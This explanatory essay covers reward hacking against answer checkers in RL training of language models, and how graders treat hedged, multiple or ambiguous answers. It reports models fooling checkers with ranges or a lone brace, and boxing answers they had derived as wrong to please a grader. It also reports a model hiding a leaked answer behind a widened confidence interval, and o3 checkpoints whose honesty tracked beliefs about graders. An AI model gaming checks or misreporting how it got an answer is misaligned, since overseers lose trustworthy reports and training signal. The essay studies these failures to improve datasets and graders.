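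**A range that contains the answer.** "Between 5 and 10" is true of the marble problem, but the answer has to be a whole number, so the range amounts to a list of six candidates. It would be a fair answer to a question that asked for bounds or a rough estimate. It is also honest if the solver presents it as partial progress, but withholding the reward is still right because the question asked how many groups there are.

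### Documented exploits

The clearest documented example of a range that fooled a checker comes from *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on models that handle both images and text. In pilot experiments, after more than 500 training iterations, a model had learned to answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language models that assigned the rewards marked these answers correct.

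The counting answer covers eleven whole numbers, and it would fit any counting problem with a small answer. It also contains the word "correct", which may have helped with a language model as the judge. The speed answer is harder to classify because it is probably true and might be acceptable in conversation, but it doesn't give the speed.

The team then required markers around the final answer and compared only the marked text with the reference answer. Its examples for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning allow only one marked answer per response. The markers show where the answer is, but the marked text can still contain a list or a range, which the comparison has to handle. Numeric matching would reject "a correct number between 0 and 10" because SymPy can't turn the phrase into a number. But for general questions about images, the team's checker uses a language model when exact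 matching fails, so a phrase like this could still reach the kind of judge it fooled before.

Exploiting the checker on one kind of task can also hurt performance on others. In another of the team's experiments, the checker for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the one for questions about several images was not. The model learned shortcuts that repeatedly exploited the weak checker. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped growing, and scores on related tests, including the mathematics test MathVista, dropped sharply.

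Huang and colleagues found that a model in mathematics training had learned to exploit the checker by submitting a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random text, rather than a list or range. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the model submitted only a brace. In its reasoning, the checker treated the brace as a set containing 0.3, equated a one-element set with its element, and accepted the answer.

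The team tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of checkers, using 471 problems. Empty symbols such as the brace fooled the team's own fine-tuned checker 29.5% of the time and the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 44.4%, but Qwen2.5-72B only 0.4%. The other tricks included fake instructions and phrases such as "The answer is correct", but no lists of candidate numbers. Anyone who tests a checker this way could easily add some. If the reference answer is 7, they could submit "6, 7 or 8" and "a number between 0 and 10".

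Neither team reports a model that learned to list several specific numbers on a mathematics problem with one answer. One likely reason is that rule-based checkers compare the whole boxed answer, so "6 or 7" fails when the correct answer is 7. Another is that a model-based checker weak enough to accept a list may also accept a brace, which requires no mathematics. But lists are also harder to notice than random text, because a list that contains the right number may look correct to the stronger model that audits the rewards. The closest case in the RLVR literature is the one from inductive reasoning, where models listed the label of every example instead of stating a rule.

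### What contests and grading prompts allow

In some contests, such as the AIME, a contestant can't list several candidate answers, because each answer must be a single whole number from 0 to 999. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, scores 30 problems from the 2026 AIME by extracting the final answer from each response.

When a problem has several correct answers, the rules depend on how many the problem asks for. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a family of models trained to compare answers and the rules behind their training. If the reference answer lists several possibilities and the question doesn't require all of them, one is enough. If the question explicitly asks for several, a response with only one is incorrect. The prompt in *ATLAS* (2025), a science benchmark, requires every part of a multi-part answer to match.

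Partial credit is less common. A rubric in *Pass or Fail?* (2026) for the mathematics exams of Greek 12-year-olds gives half marks for finding only one of an equation's two solutions. *MathReal* (2025), a benchmark of photographed problems, reports both a strict score, in which any wrong part fails the whole question, and a looser one based on the share of parts that are right.

These rules mostly concern missing answers, and fewer of them cover extra ones. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) lists correct content mixed with unrelated, incorrect content as a type of error. Under the CompassVerifier rules, a response to a multi-part question is incorrect if it gives the wrong number of final answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces the prompt that is most explicit about hedging, which was written for factual questions. The prompt permits hedges and guesses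 if the response fully includes the reference answer and contains nothing incorrect or contradictory. If the reference answer is 7, "7, though I'm not certain" passes and "6 or 7" should fail. "12 if order counts, 6 if it doesn't" should also pass when both halves are true and one is the reference answer.

Graders generally allow a response to change its answer. For mathematics, the annotation rules in *xVerify* (2025) count a later answer in place of the initial one, but they mark a response as incorrect if it keeps changing its answer without settling on one. The proof-grading prompt in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* likewise ignores abandoned attempts if a complete and correct proof follows. Its short-answer prompt gives no partial credit and marks a response as incorrect if the grader cannot extract a clear, unambiguous final answer. A grader that follows this rule literally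 would probably reject the fair reply about ordered and unordered pairs. The paper reduces this risk by rewriting problems to have a single answer and by adding "in degrees" to questions about angles.

The rules about form are more lenient. The same short-answer prompt treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal and ignores the order of a set's elements. The CompassVerifier rules count an unsimplified answer as wrong only if the question asks for simplification.

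Responses that object to the question do badly under almost all grading rules. The *ATLAS* prompt labels any refusal as invalid. Under the CompassVerifier rules, a response that calls the question unanswerable after detailed reasoning is incorrect, and one that says it needs more information is invalid. A question with serious omissions is also supposed to be marked invalid, which correctly attributes the fault to the question, but this requires someone to notice the omission.

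A few graders have a verdict for undecided responses. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) prompts its grader to return "undetermined" when a response doesn't establish a single final answer. This helps find responses that a person should read, but it is tricky to turn into a reward. If training drops undetermined responses from the group, they get no advantage, positive or negative, while wrong answers get a negative one. Hedging is then safer than guessing whenever a guess is less likely to be right than the group's average response. Giving undetermined responses a reward of 0 avoids this, and the separate verdict can still go in the log.

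A grader may also fail to follow a written rule. The CompassVerifier team tested checkers on 2,817 responses, many of which earlier checkers had disagreed about. On questions with several parts, GPT-4o judged 63.7% of the responses correctly, and the largest CompassVerifier model 93.6%. A builder who relies on a rule about the number of answers should therefore test whether the grader follows it, using examples such as the five cases above.

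### Training that asks for several answers

Some training methods ask for several answers on purpose. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, had a model put a set number of answers, $K$, in numbered slots at the end of a single chain of reasoning. The reward is the number of slots that contain a correct answer:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ is correct}]$$

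If a question has only one correct answer and the slots must all differ, the reward is 1 when any slot matches and 0 otherwise. Under a lenient checker, this same reward lets a response score higher by hedging. Listing several answers isn't an exploit here because the task asks for $K$ answers and every response gets the same number of chances, so none can beat the others in its group by making a longer list.

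Puri and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, on programming, and on general-knowledge questions from which they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. Each general-knowledge question has one stored answer. The trained model's set of answers contained it about 27% of the time, but the model's first answer was right only 19% of the time. If a test meant for single answers accepted any match, this model's score would rise by about 8 percentage points.

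Training a model to give several answers had mixed effects on the accuracy of its first answer. In medical diagnosis, a model trained to give one answer was right 50% of the time, compared with 42% for the first answer of a model trained to give three. On the general-knowledge questions the two scored the same, and in programming the first answer's accuracy rose from 29% to 49%. None of the three tasks is mathematics, so the effect there is unknown.

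In a second version, the model also gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. This version subtracts the Brier score from the reward. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). For the solver with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, stating those probabilities as confidences gives an expected reward of 0.79, while claiming certainty in A and none in the others gives 0.67. Honest confidences earn the highest expected reward, and they let a reader see which answer the model favours. But the reader still can't tell whether a confidence of 0.5 reflects unclear wording or an unfinished calculation.

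The slots have to hold different answers, or a model could fill them all with copies of its best one. According to *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the earlier method gives zero reward if a set contains duplicates. In mathematics, the duplicate test would have to recognise equal values as well as identical strings. Otherwise a model could fill three slots with 3/8, 6/16 and 0.375 and earn a reward of 3 for one answer.

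Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also found that banning duplicates isn't enough to keep the answers varied. They split the reward into components, such as the individual tests a program must pass. They then weight these components randomly many times and score each set of three answers by its best member under each weighting. The method is meant for systems that search many candidates for the best one, where settling on one approach early wastes the search. A mathematics problem with a single right-or-wrong reward has no components to weight, so the method reduces to rewarding the best answer in the set.

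### Whether disclosed ambiguity should earn the reward

People who favour a strict rule argue that a hedge leaves the reader to decide the answer. Someone who asks how many groups Tom can choose and is told "6 or 7" still has to solve the problem. Rewarding that response in training removes the pressure to learn whether the yellow pair counts. A strict rule is also simple to apply, since the grader doesn't have to judge which readings are reasonable, and it prevents a model from getting reward by inventing readings.

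This argument works well for doubts the solver could have resolved, but it is weaker when the problem omits "identical", because the solver cannot determine by further mathematics whether the answer is 7 or 15. Under a strict checker, a solver who notices the ambiguity and states it in the box gets the same 0 as one who miscounts.

The argument for leniency is that if a model always loses the reward for disclosing an ambiguity, training teaches it to sound sure when it has no grounds to be. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, and Puri and colleagues describe the incentive to guess when uncertain as a key limitation of RLVR. There is also direct evidence from mathematics, where the model that Tong and colleagues trained only on sound problems became much worse at handling missing information. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models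 often claim to prove false research statements, although it doesn't trace this to how they were rewarded.

However, rewarding a model for expressing uncertainty can make it do so too often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when RLVR teaches models to bluff, cites an experiment on two deduction tasks in which a model trained with GRPO ended up always answering "Unknown" on one of them. A checker that accepted every claim of ambiguity would encourage similar behavior, since a model can call any hard problem ambiguous.

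For ambiguous problems that ask for one answer, the best default seems to be to put one answer in the box and mention the other reading outside it. This removes much of the conflict between giving the checker a single answer and telling the reader about the ambiguity. A checker that reads only the box doesn't penalise the extra sentence, and a person who reads the whole response learns about both readings. However, the response still gets 0 if the dataset stores the answer to the other reading. Training also gives the model no reason to mention the ambiguity, since the reward is the same either way.

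A builder who wants models to point out ambiguity therefore has to reward it separately, on problems that reviewers have confirmed are ambiguous. The reward should go to responses that state each reading and answer it correctly. Like other flawed problems kept for training, these need to be mixed with sound ones, where a false claim of ambiguity gets no reward.

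## When it is fair to fit an answer's form or value to the checker

A worksheet problem is to find the area, in square centimetres, of a triangle with sides of 5 cm, 12 cm and 31 cm. No such triangle exists, because 5 + 12 is less than 31. The author almost certainly swapped two digits and meant 13. A 5, 12, 13 triangle has a right angle between the short sides, since 25 + 144 = 169, so its area is half of 5 × 12, or 30.

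A solver might box 30 instead of "30 cm²" because the instructions ask for a bare number. This changes only the form of the answer. Choosing the form to suit software is fair here because the number means the same to a person, and contests that prescribe a form expect contestants to follow it.

The solver might also explain that no triangle has these sides, that 31 is probably a misprint for 13, and that the area would then be 30. This is charitable reading, in which the solver openly answers a different question from the printed one because the problem itself gives reasons to think the author meant it.

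Or the solver might remember a website that lists the answer as 60 because whoever wrote the key forgot to halve 5 × 12. Boxing 60 because the website lists it is exploitation. No correction to the third side can make 60 true, since a triangle with sides of 5 and 12 has an area of at most 30, which it reaches when those sides meet at a right angle.

| What the solver does | Final line | Reward if the dataset stores 30 | Reward if it stores 60 |
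|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the form to the checker | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrects the misprint openly | Reading 31 as 13, the area is 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Objects and stops | No such triangle exists | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the remembered key | 60 | 0 | 1 |

The best response combines the first two rows by putting the explanation in the text and a bare 30 in the box. But if the dataset copied the website's key, the only way to earn the reward is to give an answer known to be wrong.

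Answering 60 is exploitation because the solver believes 60 is wrong. Saying that a language model "believes" something is shorthand for saying that it derives it in its reasoning and doesn't retract it. Written reasoning is usually the best evidence available, but it can leave things out.

A charitable reading also has to recover the problem the author meant, not just one the solver can solve. Changing 31 to 11 also gives a possible triangle, with an area of about 27.5, but nothing in the worksheet suggests 11. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that made this mistake when asked to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved as stated. The model quickly noticed that the statement was underspecified, tried to prove it anyway, and then set the free variables to zero, which left only a trivial case that nobody asking for the proof would have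 meant. After 56 attempts along these lines, it confidently presented a final proof that was wrong.

### When there is room only for a number

Even when an answer sheet leaves no room for explanation, the fair entry for the triangle with a side of 31 is 30. The solver believes 30 answers the question the author meant, and an author who later learned how the solver chose it would have no reason to feel deceived. If the solver can report the misprint elsewhere, it should. In RLVR it nearly always can, because the checker reads only the boxed answer and the rest of the response can mention the misprint.

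The choice is harder if the misprinted problem still has an answer. Suppose the third side is printed as 15. That triangle exists, and its area is $8\sqrt{11}$, or about 26.5. A solver may suspect that the author meant the familiar 5, 12, 13 triangle, but suspicion alone is a weak reason to answer a different question from the one printed, so the default is $8\sqrt{11}$. If the sheet accepts only whole numbers, 30 becomes the better entry. This fits the value to the checker in a sense, but the whole-number rule is part of the task and is evidence that the author meant 13.

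A leaked answer of 30 would be the same kind of evidence. But the sheet is supposed to show what the solver can work out, and a reader can't tell from a bare number that the solver chose it because of the key.

Sometimes the solver has no answer it believes, for instance because a diagram is missing. If the rules allow a blank, leaving one is the accurate reply. If they don't, the solver can enter its best guess at the true value. Readers of such an answer sheet expect ordinary guesses like this, but not guesses about which mistake the answer key contains.

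### Answer thrashing

A wrong reference answer can make a model write an answer that its own calculation contradicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls one form of this "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning alternates between two answers. In its example, a geometry problem, the model reaches the equation $-\frac{1}{2}S = -12$, which gives a triangle area of 24, but keeps writing 48. It corrects itself each time ("I keep writing 48 by accident"), then writes 48 again. Its final response correctly derives $S = 24$ but boxes 48.

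The correct answer is 24, but the model had received a higher reward for 48 during training. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems whose labels were wrong. Two analyses of this transcript supported the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer. One traced the 48 to an internal feature that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was processing the problem. The other used a tool that, when applied to the model's internal activations at a word of the problem statement, described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

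This is the behavior to expect when training gives a positive advantage for matching a wrong key. As with copying a key, the model boxes a false number and earns the reward. But the published excerpt contains no reasoning about a grader, and the model repeatedly tries to write 24, so this looks more like an error learned in training than exploitation.

The Mythos Preview card estimates that thrashing occurred in on the order of 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% below the rate in Opus 4.6's training. This implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6, or one transcript in 3,000. In most cases Mythos Preview recovered and gave the correct output, though it occasionally gave up and returned something like an empty list. The Opus 4.6 card doesn't give a frequency for thrashing. Its figure of 0.5% of training episodes is for an internal feature associated with panic and anxiety, which was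 also active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress.

Anthropic also revised its explanation in the later card. Wrong labels are not always the cause of thrashing, because Mythos Preview also thrashed over variable names in code, where there is no answer key to memorise. Memorised sequences of any kind seem able to trigger it. So the 24 and 48 case is good evidence that a wrong label can override correct reasoning, but the number of thrashing transcripts doesn't measure the number of wrong labels.

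It could also miss the worst cases, because a model that learned 48 along with a plausible derivation of 48 would show no conflict. Dataset builders can run a simple check by comparing the last value a response derives with the value it boxes, then looking at any problem where the two often differ. This would have caught the triangle problem even if the response had sounded calm.

### Reasoning about graders during training

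Thrashing shows little sign of intent, but Anthropic has also reported reasoning that is openly about the grader. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, describes a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across the model's training. An earlier model summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read some of the results.

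In about 0.1% of the episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned about pleasing a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated purpose. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or worked out the scoring formula from a published baseline score and optimised for that. In some episodes, because of what it assumed about the grader, it presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong or that it had never derived. This last behaviour is equivalent to boxing 60. The card doesn't break the 0.1% down by behaviour or subject, so the rate for wrong answers in mathematics is unknown.

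The same review found that the model reinterpreted problems it judged to contain typos, or made up missing inputs, without pointing out the discrepancy. Anthropic had seen this in earlier models too. On the worksheet, it would mean boxing 30 without mentioning 31. That is much better than boxing 60, since the solver believes 30 fits the intended problem. But the author doesn't learn of the misprint, and a reader may conclude that the impossible triangle has an area. A checker that reads only the box gives the same reward whether or not the solver mentions the correction.

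One of the card's examples combines a faulty task with reasoning about a grader. A user asked an early version of the model to schedule a lesson to go live on a certain date, but the computer's clock showed that the date had passed. It would have been sensible to ask the user, but the model instead wondered whether "the grader's environment" had a clock set to an earlier date. The model had no explicit information that a grader existed, although details such as a bare test computer with only one usable application suggested that the session was unusual.

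Anthropic also looked for awareness of a grader that the model never put into words. The team sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, recorded the model's activations at 50 random points in each, and used a trained decoder to turn them into short descriptions, which another model classified. About 5% of episodes showed signs of this unwritten awareness when nothing in the prompt had suggested a grader. In about 0.5%, the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the grader.

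The team calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The 0.5% includes episodes in which the prompt mentioned grading, and many of those may be harmless. The 0.5% and the 0.1% from the transcript review also come from different samples and definitions, so comparing them can't show how much exploitation is missing from the written reasoning. Still, the results weaken any audit that relies on reading the model's reasoning, since a response could box a number to satisfy the grader without saying so.

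The overt examples came from relatively early in training, and the team saw no clear instances of similar reasoning in the final model. The final model also made misleading claims about task success less often than earlier models did. But when Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the assessment, it noted that no evaluation tested specifically for training-gaming, or behaving in whatever way scores well in training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. The improvement is therefore evidence about the model's honesty in the situations tested, but only weak evidence about what it would do with an answer key it knew to be wrong.

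### The experiments on o3 checkpoints

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model's beliefs about a grader change what it does, which can't be learned by counting mentions of the grader. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, was a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They used checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training.

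One of their examples closely resembles the boxed 60. A late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, and the request came with what looked like stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even outputs. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4.

A single example like this is hard to interpret, and a model may distrust claims in its prompt, so the team changed the model's beliefs by further training. They wrote synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of code, such as Python list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list), while another authority prefers ordinary loops. That authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.

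The measure, called the grader gap, compares how often the two copies write in style $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%. The gap of 50 points means the model tends to follow the grader's preference. The gap would be zero for a model that ignores both preferences and negative for one that follows the user's. Swapping the preferences matters because a model trained on documents about list comprehensions might use more of them simply because it has read about them, or because it infers that users like them too. Both copies read about both styles, and in each one the user wants the opposite of what the grader wants.

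The gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than a grader, the gap stayed small and changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task requires, so it can finish only by breaking its promise. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The early checkpoint behaved much the same under both beliefs, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which one it held.

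To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. Another group had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a second model that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. The team also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps showed each model favouring the authority it had learned to please.

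This evidence has several limits when applied to mathematics data. The o3 results come from one training run, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were coding and simulated workplace dilemmas. The checks against known models used only coding style, so the honesty results are valid only if the measure also works for honesty. Most importantly, nobody varied the quality of the rewards. The gap might have grown just as much if every reference answer had been right, since a model can learn to attend to an accurate grader too. The experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put what it thinks the grader wants ahead of what the user asked for, but they don't show that wrong answer keys are the cause. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a corrected key and one with a faulty key, and compare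 their grader gaps.

### Correct answers that the solver guessed

A correct answer can also give a false impression of how the solver got it. The Mythos Preview card describes an early version of the model that was told not to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. A search that was accidentally too broad returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and deliberately widened the confidence interval around it so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version. Because the number was correct, checking the value alone could not have revealed the problem.

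*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026) studies a milder and much more common version, which it calls solution hacking, on problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The final answer is correct, but at an essential step the solution replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or recalling a likely answer and checking that it fits. In one chemistry example, the task is to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalls thallium sulfate, confirms that it is 81% metal, and stops without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), which would rule them out.

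Specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, and three models then audited 3,528 more from eleven models by vote. Among answers that had received credit, 44.1% of GPT-4.1's were flagged as hacked, the largest share of any model, and 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, the smallest. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the share was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

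The paper presents its figures as lower bounds because the automatic audit found only 61% of the hacks that the specialists had identified, but the audit also flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. If those error rates held everywhere, the audit would overcount hacks whenever the true rate was below about 30%. They don't, since the audit flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions, but low figures such as Gemini's 8.2% could still be too high or too low.

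Some of the labels are debatable too. The paper's main example gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model estimated their size from the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This counts as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it as intended. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. Unlike the thallium response, which left its answer unproved, this one only used a method that the test's designers didn't want. Searching seems fair if the problem doesn't prohibit it.

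Under the audit's instructions, a solver who skips required work does not make up for it by saying so. A solution that openly assumes "the key inequality holds for general n" still lacks a proof of that inequality. Likewise, a solver who writes "I recalled thallium sulfate and didn't check the alternatives" has been honest but has not solved the problem. The instructions do allow estimates that the solver declares as estimates and approximations that the task permits.

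The study also tested whether models would admit that they could not solve a problem rigorously when instructions prohibited shortcuts and allowed that answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost correct answers had therefore relied on shortcuts, though some had been sound.

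### Who made the mistake

One objection is that a solver who disagrees with a problem or its answer key can't know whether the mistake is its own. In most disagreements, the solver is wrong. On the Leipzig benchmark, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro's wrong attempts far outnumbered the wrong stored answers found in the later rounds. A model that "corrects" every problem it finds awkward will mostly replace sound problems with its own misreadings.

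The objection also suggests that following the key may be modest rather than dishonest. Suppose a solver is right on 80% of problems and the key on 95%, and that they err independently and never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the key is right 79% of the time and the solver 17%. Under those conditions, a solver who sees the key should change their mind, and would then no longer believe that the key's answer is false. If the solver is instead right 99% of the time and the key still 95%, the solver is right in 83% of the disagreements.

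Agreeing with a key is not always exploitation. It becomes exploitation when the solver still thinks the answer is false, as with the triangle, where a one-line argument rules out 60 however reliable the website usually is. A solver that sincerely changes its mind because of the key should still say so, because otherwise it presents someone else's result as its own work. Usually the solver hasn't seen the key, and a guess about what it contains is much weaker evidence than the key itself.

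Solvers can avoid much of the difficulty with misprints by stating the correction they assumed, since a reader who sees only the answer can't check it. "If 31 should be 13, the area is 30" is true whoever made the mistake. If the worksheet really had 13 and the solver misread it, the reader can spot the misreading and quickly correct it.

But the sentence doesn't establish that the author meant 13 or guarantee the reward. A model could also learn to claim a misprint insincerely whenever a small change would make the problem easier, just as it could learn to call hard problems ambiguous. A claimed misprint therefore still needs a reason that someone can check, which here is that 5 + 12 is less than 31.

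A false final answer can do harm even when the response discloses that it is false. A response might explain that the area is 30 and then box 60 "to match the key". Someone who reads the whole response learns the correct area, but the checker checks only the boxed 60. If the dataset also stores 60, training makes the whole pattern more likely, including discarding a correct result.

The explanations are useful to the builder even when they don't affect the reward. If several independent responses to one problem include the claim that a side of 31 is impossible, that claim is specific enough for a reviewer to check in seconds. A builder can search the training log for such claims and get a list of suspect problems with almost no effort, but only while the model still writes them.
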